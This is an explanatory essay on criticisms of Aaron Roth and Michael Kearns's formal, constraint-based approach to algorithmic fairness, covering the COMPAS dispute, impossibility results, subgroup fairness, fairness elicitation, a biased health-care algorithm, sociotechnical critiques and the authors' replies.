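# Criticisms of Aaron Roth's formal approach to algorithmic fairness, and the replies

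## How Kearns and Roth define fairness for an algorithm

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether automated decisions about people, such as who receives a loan, a university place or parole, treat different groups acceptably. Aaron Roth, a professor of computer and cognitive science at the University of Pennsylvania, works on its mathematical side. Penn gave him its 2025–26 Heilmeier research award for this work and related work on privacy, according to Penn Almanac's *Aaron Roth*. In 2019 Roth and his Penn colleague Michael Kearns published *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book for general readers. They argue for a formal approach, in which designers state a social value such as fairness as a precise mathematical condition and build the algorithm to meet it. Sociologists, philosophers, legal scholars and some computer scientists object that such conditions leave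 out context, power and the institutions in which injustice begins, though many of these critics write about the whole field and do not name Roth.

### Where the bias comes from

In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), a summary of their book, Kearns and Roth argue that engineers must be ethical themselves but that this is "far from sufficient". They think most documented cases of algorithmic bias involve no ill will. Roth made the same point at a public event in January 2020 (transcribed in Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm*, 2020). He said a malicious programmer would in some ways be easier to deal with, because regulators already have ways of handling malfeasance.

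Kearns and Roth locate the problem in the ordinary procedure of machine learning. An engineer picks an objective, usually to make as few mistakes as possible on past cases, and a program searches a vast space of possible models for the one that scores best. Nobody writes the rule that decides, for example, who gets a loan, and the engineer can be confident of little about the chosen model except its score. If one model has even slightly lower error than another, the program will select it despite a huge racial disparity, because the objective doesn't penalize the disparity.

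Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe several ways this goes wrong. Courts want to predict who will commit a crime, but they have records only of whom the police arrested. Arrests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for crime, and where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records exaggerate crime there. Even with sound data, a model that minimises average error will fit the majority, because the majority contributes most of the errors. A court also learns whether a prisoner reoffends only if it releases that prisoner, so the data depend on earlier decisions. Gathering better data means taking risks that may fall mostly on one group.

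### The method, and an example from college admissions

In a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, Kearns used an example to show how easily a model can discriminate. A college has records of past students' school grades, their scores on the SAT (a standard admissions test) and whether they did well. In the majority population, slightly fewer than half succeeded, and a straight line across the chart of grades and scores separates successes from failures with few mistakes. In a much smaller minority population, exactly half succeeded, and a line can separate successes from failures perfectly. But that line is lower on the chart, because minority families cannot pay for tutoring and repeated attempts at the test, so minority students' scores are lower at the same level of ability.

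Now the college fits one line to everyone. The minority is so small that the most accurate single line is nearly the majority's line, and every qualified minority applicant falls below it. The false rejection rate, the share of qualified people in a group whom the algorithm rejects, is 100% for the minority and close to zero for the majority.

Kearns and Roth's remedy is to change what the program searches for. Somebody first names the groups to protect and the mistake that counts as harm, here the rejection of a qualified applicant. (In criminal justice the harmful mistake might be the opposite one, a false prediction of danger.) The designer then sets a fairness constraint, a limit on how far the rate of that harm may differ between groups, and looks for the most accurate model that respects it. For a model h and two groups A and B, with FRR for the false rejection rate, the problem reads:

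minimise error(h), subject to |FRR_A(h) − FRR_B(h)| ≤ δ

The limit δ is adjustable, and Kearns calls it a knob. At 0 the two rates must be identical, at 0.05 they may differ by up to five percentage points, and at 1 the constraint has no effect and the college returns to its original line. A looser limit rules out fewer models, so the lowest achievable error falls or stays the same as δ grows. Solving the problem for many values of δ and plotting error against unfairness gives the trade-off curve, the set of best achievable combinations of the two. Kearns and Roth leave the choice of a point on the curve to policymakers.

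The constraint restricts the model's decisions but not the information that goes into them. Kearns thinks the older remedy of hiding race from the model is a mistake. American postcodes predict race rather well, so the model can recover much of what the designer removed. Hiding race can also do direct harm. In the admissions case, a separate line for each population would make fewer errors overall and reject fewer qualified minority applicants.

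That last point complicates a claim Kearns and Roth often make. In *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help*, a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American, they wrote of "inescapable trade-offs between fairness and utility". Yet the college faces its trade-off only because it must use a single line. Roth conceded at Brookings that people like him perhaps talk about trade-offs more than they should. His example was a health-care product meant to find the sickest patients, which used future medical costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the product underrated their needs. Predicting health itself would improve both accuracy and fairness. Kearns added that health data would cost money to collect, which is why the company had used medical costs.

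Where a trade-off remains, Kearns has a good argument for measuring it. He told the journalist Daniel Akst that a lender who refuses to look at the trade-off curve still makes some choice between accuracy and fairness, and may end up both less accurate and less fair than it could have been.

### Why the definitions conflict

Someone who accepts the method still has to choose which rate to equalise, and reasonable choices can be incompatible because groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome in question. For example, a model might flag people it predicts have some outcome in two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the people who have the outcome, and 80% of the people it flags have it. A flag is therefore equally reliable in both groups.

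| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged (80% correctly) | 375 | 150 |
| Flagged wrongly | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. It is four times as high in group A (15%) as in group B (3.75%). Nobody designed this gap, and no model that finds 60% of the true cases in each group and is correct in 80% of its flags could close it. To raise group B's rate to 15% while still finding 60% of its true cases, the model would have to flag 120 people wrongly and 120 rightly, so only half of its flags in that group would be correct. To lower group A's rate to 3.75% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the model could find only 15% of the true cases there.

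Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FNR for the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups share the same PPV and FNR but differ in p, their false positive rates must differ.

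Chouldechova wrote the paper because of a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants labeled high-risk, the same share of each race reoffended. Chouldechova went back to ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both statements correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and when the rates differ that much, a score that meets Northpointe's standard cannot also meet ProPublica's.

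Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that take many values. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. The average score in each group then equals its base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Suppose also that people without the outcome have the same average score x in both groups, and people with it have the same average score y. Each group's base rate p must then satisfy p = (1 − p)x + py. For given x and y, only one value of p solves this equation, so the two groups must have the same base rate unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

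Kearns and Roth do not dispute any of this. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), a survey they co-wrote, identifies at least six kinds of fairness and concludes that they cannot all be satisfied at once. Its example starts with 1,000 imaginary women on parole, half of whom fail, and a model that is wrong 40% of the time by every measure. It then applies the model to 1,500 men, with the same number of successes but twice as many failures. The model still misclassifies 40% of the men who succeed and 40% of those who fail, but 57% of its predictions of success are wrong for men, compared with 40% for women. Retuning the model brings the 57% down to 40%, but it then misses 20% of the men who fail, compared with 40% of the women who fail.

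### Privacy as the precedent

Kearns and Roth are confident that a formal definition can still be worth having, largely because of differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy introduced around 2005. It requires that nobody who sees the result of a computation can tell much better than by guessing whether a particular person's data went into it. Designers meet this requirement by adding a measured amount of random noise. Within about fifteen years, the idea went from theory papers to Apple's phones and the 2020 United States census. Kearns and Roth hope that fairness can follow the same path, even though no single definition captures everything that "privacy" or "fairness" means.

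Roth does not expect the parallel between privacy and fairness to be exact, because he thinks fairness will always have several competing definitions, while privacy has something close to a single right one. He explained this in getAbstract's *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Even an algorithm that fully meets one definition may guarantee little to individuals. Equal false rejection rates, for example, are only averages over large groups. If a bank wrongly refuses a black applicant, Kearns told getAbstract, it is "cold comfort" that the bank wrongly refuses white applicants just as often. Other researchers have proposed guarantees for individuals, such as requiring an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. But Chouldechova and Roth point out that this rule requires an agreed measure of who is similar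 to whom, and that agreeing on one is itself a hard question of fairness.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu propose a definition between group and individual fairness. They imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a model that accepts only black men and white women. The model accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair when race and sex are checked separately, yet it rejects every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

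Their answer, subgroup fairness, extends the constraint to a very large collection of combined groups, limited to those that a reasonably simple rule about protected attributes can pick out. Without this limit, a critic could define a group afterwards as the people the model got wrong, and any model that makes mistakes would be unfair to that group. In the version for false positives, the weight of a subgroup (the share of the whole population that belongs to it and lacks the outcome) multiplied by the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate must not exceed a chosen number γ. This allows larger gaps for smaller subgroups. With γ at 0.005, a subgroup of weight 10% may be at most five percentage points from the overall rate, but a subgroup of weight 1% may be fifty points away. They accept this because a sample contains too few members of a tiny group to estimate its error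 rate reliably.

Checking the condition is difficult because even ten yes-or-no attributes yield more than a thousand combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that the task is equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes alone, a known problem in learning theory. If such a rule predicts better than chance, the model is treating some subgroup differently. The problem is intractable in the worst case, but standard learning methods often solve it well enough in practice, and the training procedure Kearns and colleagues designed relies on this. The procedure is a game between two programs, played over many rounds. In each round, the Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the Learner adjusts the model to balance accuracy against the violations found so far.

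The same four researchers then tried the procedure on four real datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). The datasets covered crime rates in American communities, law students, school pupils and adult incomes. On the crime data they cut the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup of weight 10%, this means the gap fell from 26 points to less than five. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%, which is a third more mistakes. They generally describe the loss of accuracy as "mild costs", which seems generous in this case. On the data about school pupils, the violation fell to zero and the error rate rose by two points.

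They also trained models to be fair on one attribute at a time, then audited them for unfairness on combinations of attributes. On three of the four datasets, these models did much worse on subgroup fairness than models trained for it. On the law school data, they did nearly as well. Gerrymandering therefore does arise without anyone intending it. The evidence that training for subgroup fairness fixes the problem is weaker, because they measured their results on the same records they had used for training, and on the income data the procedure had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds.

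*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still uses the gerrymandering problem to argue for auditing combined groups. The mathematics doesn't determine which attributes should define the subgroups. Race and sex are obvious candidates, but Chouldechova and Roth ask whether a style of clothing that is innocuous by itself should count when combined with race or gender.

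## Can fairness be put into numbers that people agree on?

People must make many choices that the mathematics doesn't settle, including which attributes define a subgroup, and some reviewers of *The Ethical Algorithm* doubted that people could agree on them. The reviewer in AI and Faith's *Book Reviews* quotes Kearns and Roth's admission that finding quantitative definitions "that many of us can agree on" is among their greatest challenges. The reviewer was unconvinced that people can reach a consensus on values at all, "much less on quantitative moral definitions".

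Andrei Rogobete raises similar doubts in his review, *“The Ethical Algorithm” by Michael Kearns & Aaron Roth*, written for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets & Ethics. He thinks Kearns and Roth are at times "overly zealous" in seeing the world only through computer science. Social values change and are partly subjective, so he asks whether designers would have to keep updating their algorithms, and who would decide what the values are.

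Rogobete still recommended the book, and much of the reception was favourable. Eric Gossett (2021), in *Book Reviews* in Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith, accepted the case for precise definitions and raised no objection to quantifying social goals. Lam (2021), in *Book review*, wanted every software engineering graduate of the University of Waterloo to know the book's ideas. *A Book Review of The Ethical Algorithm* (2021), in Legal Information Management, applied the book's lessons to the work of legal information professionals. A reviewer for the Cato Institute found many of the proposed solutions helpful but was disappointed by the short final chapter, which fell back on a "case-by-case" approach. In the blog post *ethical algorithm* (2023), the head of the AI ethics committee at HCSC, an American health insurer, reported enjoying the book but getting little help from it with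 the committee's reviews of projects for bias.

### What Kearns and Roth concede

The sceptical reviewers conflate the claim that a number cannot capture fairness with the claim that people will not agree on which number to use. Either can be true without the other. A number might match one person's idea of fairness exactly while everyone else rejects it, and an industry can settle on a number that measures the wrong thing.

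Kearns and Roth largely accept the first claim, since they do not expect any one definition to capture everything that fairness means. They make a narrower case for definitions, pointing out that lawmakers can use a vague word and leave the hard cases to courts, but a program that searches for the best model must be given a definition of unfairness in advance. They also think that defining a value exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in vague language.

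Their main example is anonymised data. In his Carnegie Council talk, Kearns imagined a hospital that removes names from its records and gives ages only by decade. Someone who knows that their 55-year-old neighbour, Rebecca, was a patient there finds two records that could be hers. In records released the same way by a second hospital, three could be hers. Only one patient fits both sets, so the searcher learns that Rebecca has HIV. Gossett retells a similar real case from the book. In the 1990s, the governor of Massachusetts promised state employees that their published medical records were anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, a doctoral student, bought a list of voters for $20 and used it to find the governor's own record.

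This is a good argument for precision, but it only partly applies to fairness. Everyone involved in the privacy case wanted the records to stay private, and closer thinking showed that the method failed to do that. In the COMPAS dispute, closer thinking showed that ProPublica and Northpointe wanted different things, but it did not resolve their disagreement.

Roth expects fairness always to have competing definitions, and he accepts the second claim too. He told getAbstract that people immediately ask whom a definition protects, how much protection they should get, and whether the aim is to help people who are disadvantaged now or to redress a past injustice. Kearns answered that only the stakeholders in each area where an algorithm is used need to agree, not society as a whole. That is a smaller task but not obviously an easy one, since ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about a single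 score in a single county.

Kearns went further at the Carnegie Council in November 2019, before most of these reviews appeared. He called the existing definitions of fairness "received wisdom". He predicted that once they prove costly, people will ask who decided which group to protect and what counts as harm to it, and he didn't think there were great answers. He also said that researchers knew very little about ordinary people's notions of fairness, and that social scientists should study them.

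### Asking people for their judgements

Kearns mentioned early results from one attempt to find out, *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020), which he and Roth first posted with four colleagues in 2019. They ask who gets to define what is fair, and think researchers alone are unlikely to be the right people. They assume that people often cannot explain their idea of fairness but can recognise fair and unfair treatment in particular cases. So they ask people to compare pairs of individuals, and they turn the answers into fairness constraints.

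They recruited 43 undergraduates at a research university and showed each one 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. For each pair, the student decided whether an algorithm should treat the two people equally. One pair was a white man of 25 with six prior offences and a black man of 29 with ten, both charged with felonies. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the person had reoffended. They received no guidance about fairness. A student who thought that police watch black men more closely could discount some of the second man's record and mark the pair as equal.

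A program then looked for the most accurate model that respected one student's judgements:

minimise error(h), subject to |p(a) − p(b)| ≤ γ for every pair (a, b) the student marked as equal

Here p(a) is the probability that the model, which may choose partly at random, predicts that person a will reoffend. If γ is 0.1, the model is not allowed to give one man in a marked pair an 80% chance of that prediction and the other a 50% chance. The training procedure is a game between two programs, like the one for subgroup fairness.

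The results varied widely between students. For some, the program could remove most of the unfairness with only slightly more errors. For others, it could do no better than mix the most accurate model with random guesses. The model was wrong 32% of the time without any constraint, and 50% of the time under the most demanding students' constraints, the same as tossing a coin. Error rates tended to be higher for students who marked more pairs (the correlation was about 0.69), but the number of pairs explains only part of the variation. Even among students who marked about 16 pairs each, error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points at the same value of γ.

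Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints, treating the students as a panel. Together, the constraints reduced accuracy as much as those of the most demanding individuals did. But when the program could choose which constraints to break, it recovered all the lost accuracy with an average violation of roughly 25%. The researchers take this to mean that about a quarter of the constraints caused the entire loss.

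The study is a fair answer to the claim that numbers cannot capture fairness, because it shows that a program can act on a student's judgements even if they follow no simple formula. It does much less to resolve disagreement. The framework accepts contradictory judgements and weights each one by the share of people who hold it. This amounts to a voting rule, which somebody has to choose. In the pooled experiment, the program set aside the judgements that would have reduced accuracy the most, and those may have been the ones people cared about most.

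The researchers also deliberately limited the constraints to comparisons between people, so a model can satisfy them by treating both members of a pair equally badly. They illustrate this with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that police at a protest had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit everyone else too.

The students were also not people affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS from the students' answers. Two of Jung's coauthors, Stapleton and Wu, joined a follow-up study with participants closer to the decision. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social workers or social work students, for about 90 minutes each, about a tool that helps child abuse hotline staff decide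 which reports to investigate. Participants considered five attributes, including the family's race and the child's age, and said which rules a fair algorithm should follow for each.

In two-thirds of their answers, the twelve participants wanted equal error rates across groups. Only 43% of answers supported flagging equal shares of each group as high risk, and 42% supported hiding group membership from the algorithm. Participants split six to six on whether to hide race. One parent feared that using race would make "room for systemic racism", while a social work student wanted the algorithm to use race to give people of colour priority. When participants compared individual children, they agreed on few pairs, and some found the cases hard to take in because each had so many details. Twelve people are too few to establish much, but they agreed more about a general rule than about particular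 cases, which gives some reason to doubt the idea of starting from cases.

Researchers have since done more of the work that Kearns called for. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), for example, asked members of the public to judge algorithms for hiring and bail. Participants also rated how fair such decisions are in their country, then how fair they would be if the algorithm were in use. Surveys like this can show where people disagree, but a majority view is not a consensus.

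### When the industry agreed on the wrong number

The health-care product that Roth discussed at Brookings shows that people can agree on an inaccurate measure. It used future medical costs as a proxy for illness. Predicting costs was standard practice, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the product's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically candidates for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients went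 on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because that simulation relied on knowing how ill patients actually were, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

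| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that, by one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to predict a combination of health and cost instead, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

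This case partly supports both sides. The sceptics are right that a number everyone found reasonable failed to capture what mattered. But the researchers discovered this through measurement, by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Doctors' judgement had not corrected the problem. They saw further information about patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme, yet 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were black, compared with the 18.3% that would have resulted from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

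The case also shows that a fairness constraint can fail when an algorithm predicts the wrong thing. If the company had required equal false rejection rates while still predicting cost, a "qualified" patient would have meant an expensive one. A black patient as ill as an enrolled white patient, but with lower bills, would have counted as correctly rejected, so the constraint would not have measured the harm. Requiring the programme to select equal shares of each race would have been worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but already 17.7% of those selected, so fewer of them would have been selected under that rule.

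Kearns and Roth cite this study as an example of a bad proxy, so they would not dispute the diagnosis. But their method begins after someone has decided what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the remedy was a better target and required no new technique for fitting the model. They wrote that finding that target takes "deep understanding of the domain", which gives some support to Rogobete's complaint about looking only through computer science. Formal tools may still help with the choice. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used records from only 1,024 patients to test a measure for detecting a biased target. It found that the measure could pick the least biased of the same three targets, chronic conditions, though someone first had to think of recording them.

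## Does a fair algorithm leave an unfair institution untouched?

Changing what the health-care product predicted directed more care to sick black patients, but it did not address the reasons they had received less care before. Critics who take a sociotechnical view make this criticism of the whole field. They study an algorithm together with the people, rules and institutions around it, and they think fairness is a property of that whole system. They argue that a designer who corrects only the algorithm may leave the injustice in place.

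### From the score to the judge

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for researchers who treat fairness as a property of software. One of these, the framing trap, is a failure to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The paper's main example is the risk score that many American courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A designer can guarantee something about the score, but the defendant's release depends on the judge, and judges follow scores only some of the time.

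Suppose a score wrongly labels 20% of harmless defendants in each racial group as dangerous, so it meets its fairness constraint exactly. But if judges overrule half of these mistakes for white defendants and a quarter for black defendants, they will jail 10% of harmless white defendants and 15% of harmless black defendants.

Judges' responses to risk scores produced a racial gap in Kentucky, according to research by Megan Stevenson quoted in Narayanan (2025), *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* After the state introduced the scores, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Black and white defendants within any one county saw similar increases in release, but white defendants gained more across the state, a difference that an audit of the score alone would not have detected.

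The other traps need less explanation:

- **Portability:** a designer reuses a method in a setting where its assumptions fail.
- **Formalism:** a formula leaves out parts of fairness that depend on procedure or context. Firing someone because of race is illegal, for example, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is identical.
- **Ripple effect:** a new tool changes the institution that adopts it. Judges who see a risk score every day may come to care more about danger and less about rehabilitation.
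- **Solutionism:** nobody asks whether the problem needs an algorithm. A court could instead release nearly everyone charged with a nonviolent crime.

Selbst and colleagues say they are criticising the field's general method rather than individual papers, and none of their paper's 73 references is to work by Kearns or Roth. Their criticism still applies to Kearns and Roth's early work. The subgroup fairness experiments, for instance, used one procedure and one kind of fairness definition on data as different as crime rates and adult incomes.

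### A perfect prediction can still do harm

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) quotes the survey of criminal justice that Kearns and Roth co-wrote, which concluded that "total fairness cannot be achieved". Green accepts the mathematics behind that conclusion but thinks it looks like a dead end only to people who study one decision in isolation.

Green imagines a risk score with no false positives or false negatives in any group, which would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. If Broward County's recorded reoffending rates are accurate, a court that jailed every defendant the score flagged there would jail 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green attributes such gaps largely to past and present discrimination, so he thinks the court would be punishing black communities for conditions imposed on them.

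Green's alternative, substantive fairness, judges an algorithm by its effect on existing social inequality as well as by its treatment of cases. He argues that the conflict between definitions is so troubling because groups differ in the outcome being predicted and the institution punishes people for that outcome. Reformers can work on either condition. Better schooling, welfare and housing can reduce the difference in risk before the decision, and courts can make a high score less damaging after it. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Other jurisdictions respond to high risk with social support. He considers what algorithms could contribute only after these reforms, and suggests, for example, that they could help states clear old criminal records.

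Green's approach is a better guide to reforming courts than to deciding the cases already before them. The impossibility results have never applied when base rates are equal, but equalizing them could take decades. Until then, a court that detains anyone on the basis of risk has to choose between definitions of fairness, though detaining fewer people lowers the stakes. Green acknowledges that his approach offers no precise roadmap and that people will dispute which inequalities are unjust.

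Other critics look beyond the single decision. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that fairness metrics overlook structural injustice, disadvantage that arises from how institutions work together rather than from any one unfair decision. Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim want citizens, not only developers, to have democratic control over how society uses algorithms. Jenny Davis and Apryl Williams would replace the goal of fairness with the goal of repairing past harm.

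### A bandage for a bandage

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spent years working on algorithmic fairness and co-wrote a textbook on it, an experience he describes as an exercise in disillusionment. He cites the survey Kearns and Roth co-wrote only in passing. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Comparing groups cannot settle two issues: jailing people for crimes they might commit is controversial whatever their race, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score.

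Narayanan's strongest example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested a video-interview tool called Retorio, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the candidate's score considerably. Such a tool could treat every race equally and still be useless. It would also be used mainly on applicants for low-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and a fairness definition applied to one system at a time cannot capture that. Narayanan thinks employers buy these tools partly to avoid admitting that their hiring process is broken. Making the tools fair, "a bandage for a bandage", would leave that process broken.

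He also disagrees with Kearns and Roth's method, which is to impose fairness metrics as constraints. He thinks designers should never do this, and that the metrics can at best help people notice a problem in the wider system.

Narayanan is also dissatisfied with the field's structural critics. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale described a "second wave" of work on algorithmic accountability, which concerns whether some systems should exist at all. Narayanan considers that question vital but blunt, and wants a third wave that studies institutions while keeping the technical detail.

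### What Kearns and Roth concede

Before Green and Narayanan wrote, Kearns and Roth had accepted much of this. In their 2020 letter, they say that fairness research tends to focus "myopically" on isolated problems, whereas unfairness usually arises in "larger sociotechnical systems". The wording is close to that of Selbst and colleagues, but the letter does not cite them, so it is hard to call the letter a reply.

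Kearns was blunter in an interview, Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), where he said, "Algorithms can't solve social problems." If racist policing distorts arrest records, he argued, the remedy for the racism is better policy, oversight and education. He noted that a biased credit model can shut a person out of every bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only one, but he saw an advantage in automation because the model can be corrected in one place.

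In his talk the month before, recorded by the Carnegie Council, Kearns said that he and Roth offer technical fixes alongside laws and regulation, partly because companies can adopt them sooner. He also said that algorithms should never do some things, and he has raised killing in war as a decision that may not belong to them. He thereby concedes the point about solutionism, at least in principle, because no fairness constraint can determine which decisions algorithms should never make.

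Kearns and Roth began working with Amazon Web Services in 2020. About three years later, their Amazon Science article *Responsible AI in the wild* described what they had learned. They still considered their definitions and algorithms relevant, but as "only one component" of a chain that runs from data to customers and end users. Speech recordings, for example, carry no label for race, so the team compared error rates across accents and dialects and collected self-reported demographics from some speakers. They also wrote that a supplier cannot anticipate every use. A hospital might use a transcription service near a machine whose hum was absent from the test data, and the noise might increase errors more for some accents than for others.

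One partial answer is to publish a card for each service, as AWS does, stating its intended uses and limitations. This is close to what Selbst and colleagues recommend for avoiding the portability trap. According to VentureBeat, the card for face matching excludes images too blurry for a human to recognise.

The Amazon account is a company publication, and it deals mostly with whether a product works equally well in a new setting, which is a separate question from whether the customer should be using it. Amazon faced the second question in 2020, when it suspended police use of its facial recognition software after the murder of George Floyd, and greater accuracy across groups would not have answered it.

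### Adding employers and police to the model

In reply, Kearns and Roth propose extending the mathematics to the wider system. Roth had already begun to do this in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018), which follows students from a college entrance exam to a job. That paper appeared at the same conference in January 2019 as the one by Selbst and colleagues.

In the model, two groups of students differ in their distribution of ability. Exam scores and college grades measure ability with random error but without bias. An employer knows each group's distribution and hires a graduate if the graduate's expected ability, given everything the employer can see, is worth the cost. The college has two possible goals. One is equal opportunity, where students of the same ability have the same chance of being admitted and then hired. The other is that employers have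 no reason to consider a graduate's group.

Using the same exam cut-off for everyone can fail on both counts. Suppose first that there is no exam, that average ability is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and that ability within each group varies as much as the error in grades. The employer's best estimate of a graduate's ability is halfway between the grade and the group average. If the employer wants an estimated ability of at least 1, a graduate from the first group needs a grade of 1 and a graduate from the second needs a 2. Taking the exam into account narrows this gap but does not generally close it.

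The college can meet both goals if it withholds grades and sets a high enough cut-off, because every graduate is then worth hiring. If it reports informative grades and employers' hiring costs vary, it can meet neither goal under any admissions rule that never penalises a higher exam score, unless it admits nobody. This proves what the critics had argued informally, that a rule that is fair at one stage can produce unfairness at the next.

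Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, a group that again includes Roth, let the algorithm influence the behaviour it judges. People decide whether to commit a crime, and a court then convicts or acquits them on imperfect evidence. Since the court sometimes convicts innocent people, a person commits the crime if:

gain from crime − value of the legal alternative > penalty × [P(convicted | guilty) − P(convicted | innocent)]

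The groups differ in their gains from crime, the penalties they face and their legal alternatives, such as access to jobs, but the evidence depends only on what a person did. To minimize crime, the court maximizes the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's. The same standard of evidence does this for both groups, so they have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

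Convictions are less reliable for the group with less crime, because a larger share of the people convicted are innocent. To even this out, a court would have to convict members of the group with more crime on weaker evidence. That would punish them partly for their group's crime rate, which they cannot control, and so give them less reason to obey the law. In this model, the goal of reducing crime therefore favours ProPublica's standard over Northpointe's. The result still holds when police choose whom to inspect, but it needs further assumptions if evidence is less reliable for one group.

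How well these models meet the objection depends on the critic. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element in the analysis and stating its limits clearly. Both models include one, and Kannan and colleagues devote a section to limitations. Green, however, says that putting substantive equality into a mathematical model would not bring about the change he wants.

The models support some of Green's concern. Kannan and colleagues take all inequality before college as given and assume that college does not change students' abilities. Jung and colleagues do not model why legal opportunities differ. Their model implies that better legal alternatives would reduce crime, which is Green's own proposal, but the court can change only its rule for convicting people. These models include more than earlier ones but still leave out the reform he cares about most. That omission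 is a modeling choice, since someone could add a government that spends money on jobs.

More recent work moves a little closer to Green's position. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when people respond to an algorithm, its designer may be able to equalise base rates, which removes the conflict between fairness definitions. But the designer does this by changing people's incentives, and two groups could have equal base rates while remaining unequal in wealth, schooling and much else.

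### Do technical fixes help or delay reform?

Narayanan says it is surprisingly hard to find many cases that were understood as discrimination and adequately remedied. He gives three that fit to varying degrees. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, and Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program after finding that it was biased against women. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these results. The Amazon case is an odd example of technical repair, since the company's remedy was to stop using the tool. The health-care product is a better example, because changing its target removed most of the measured disparity.

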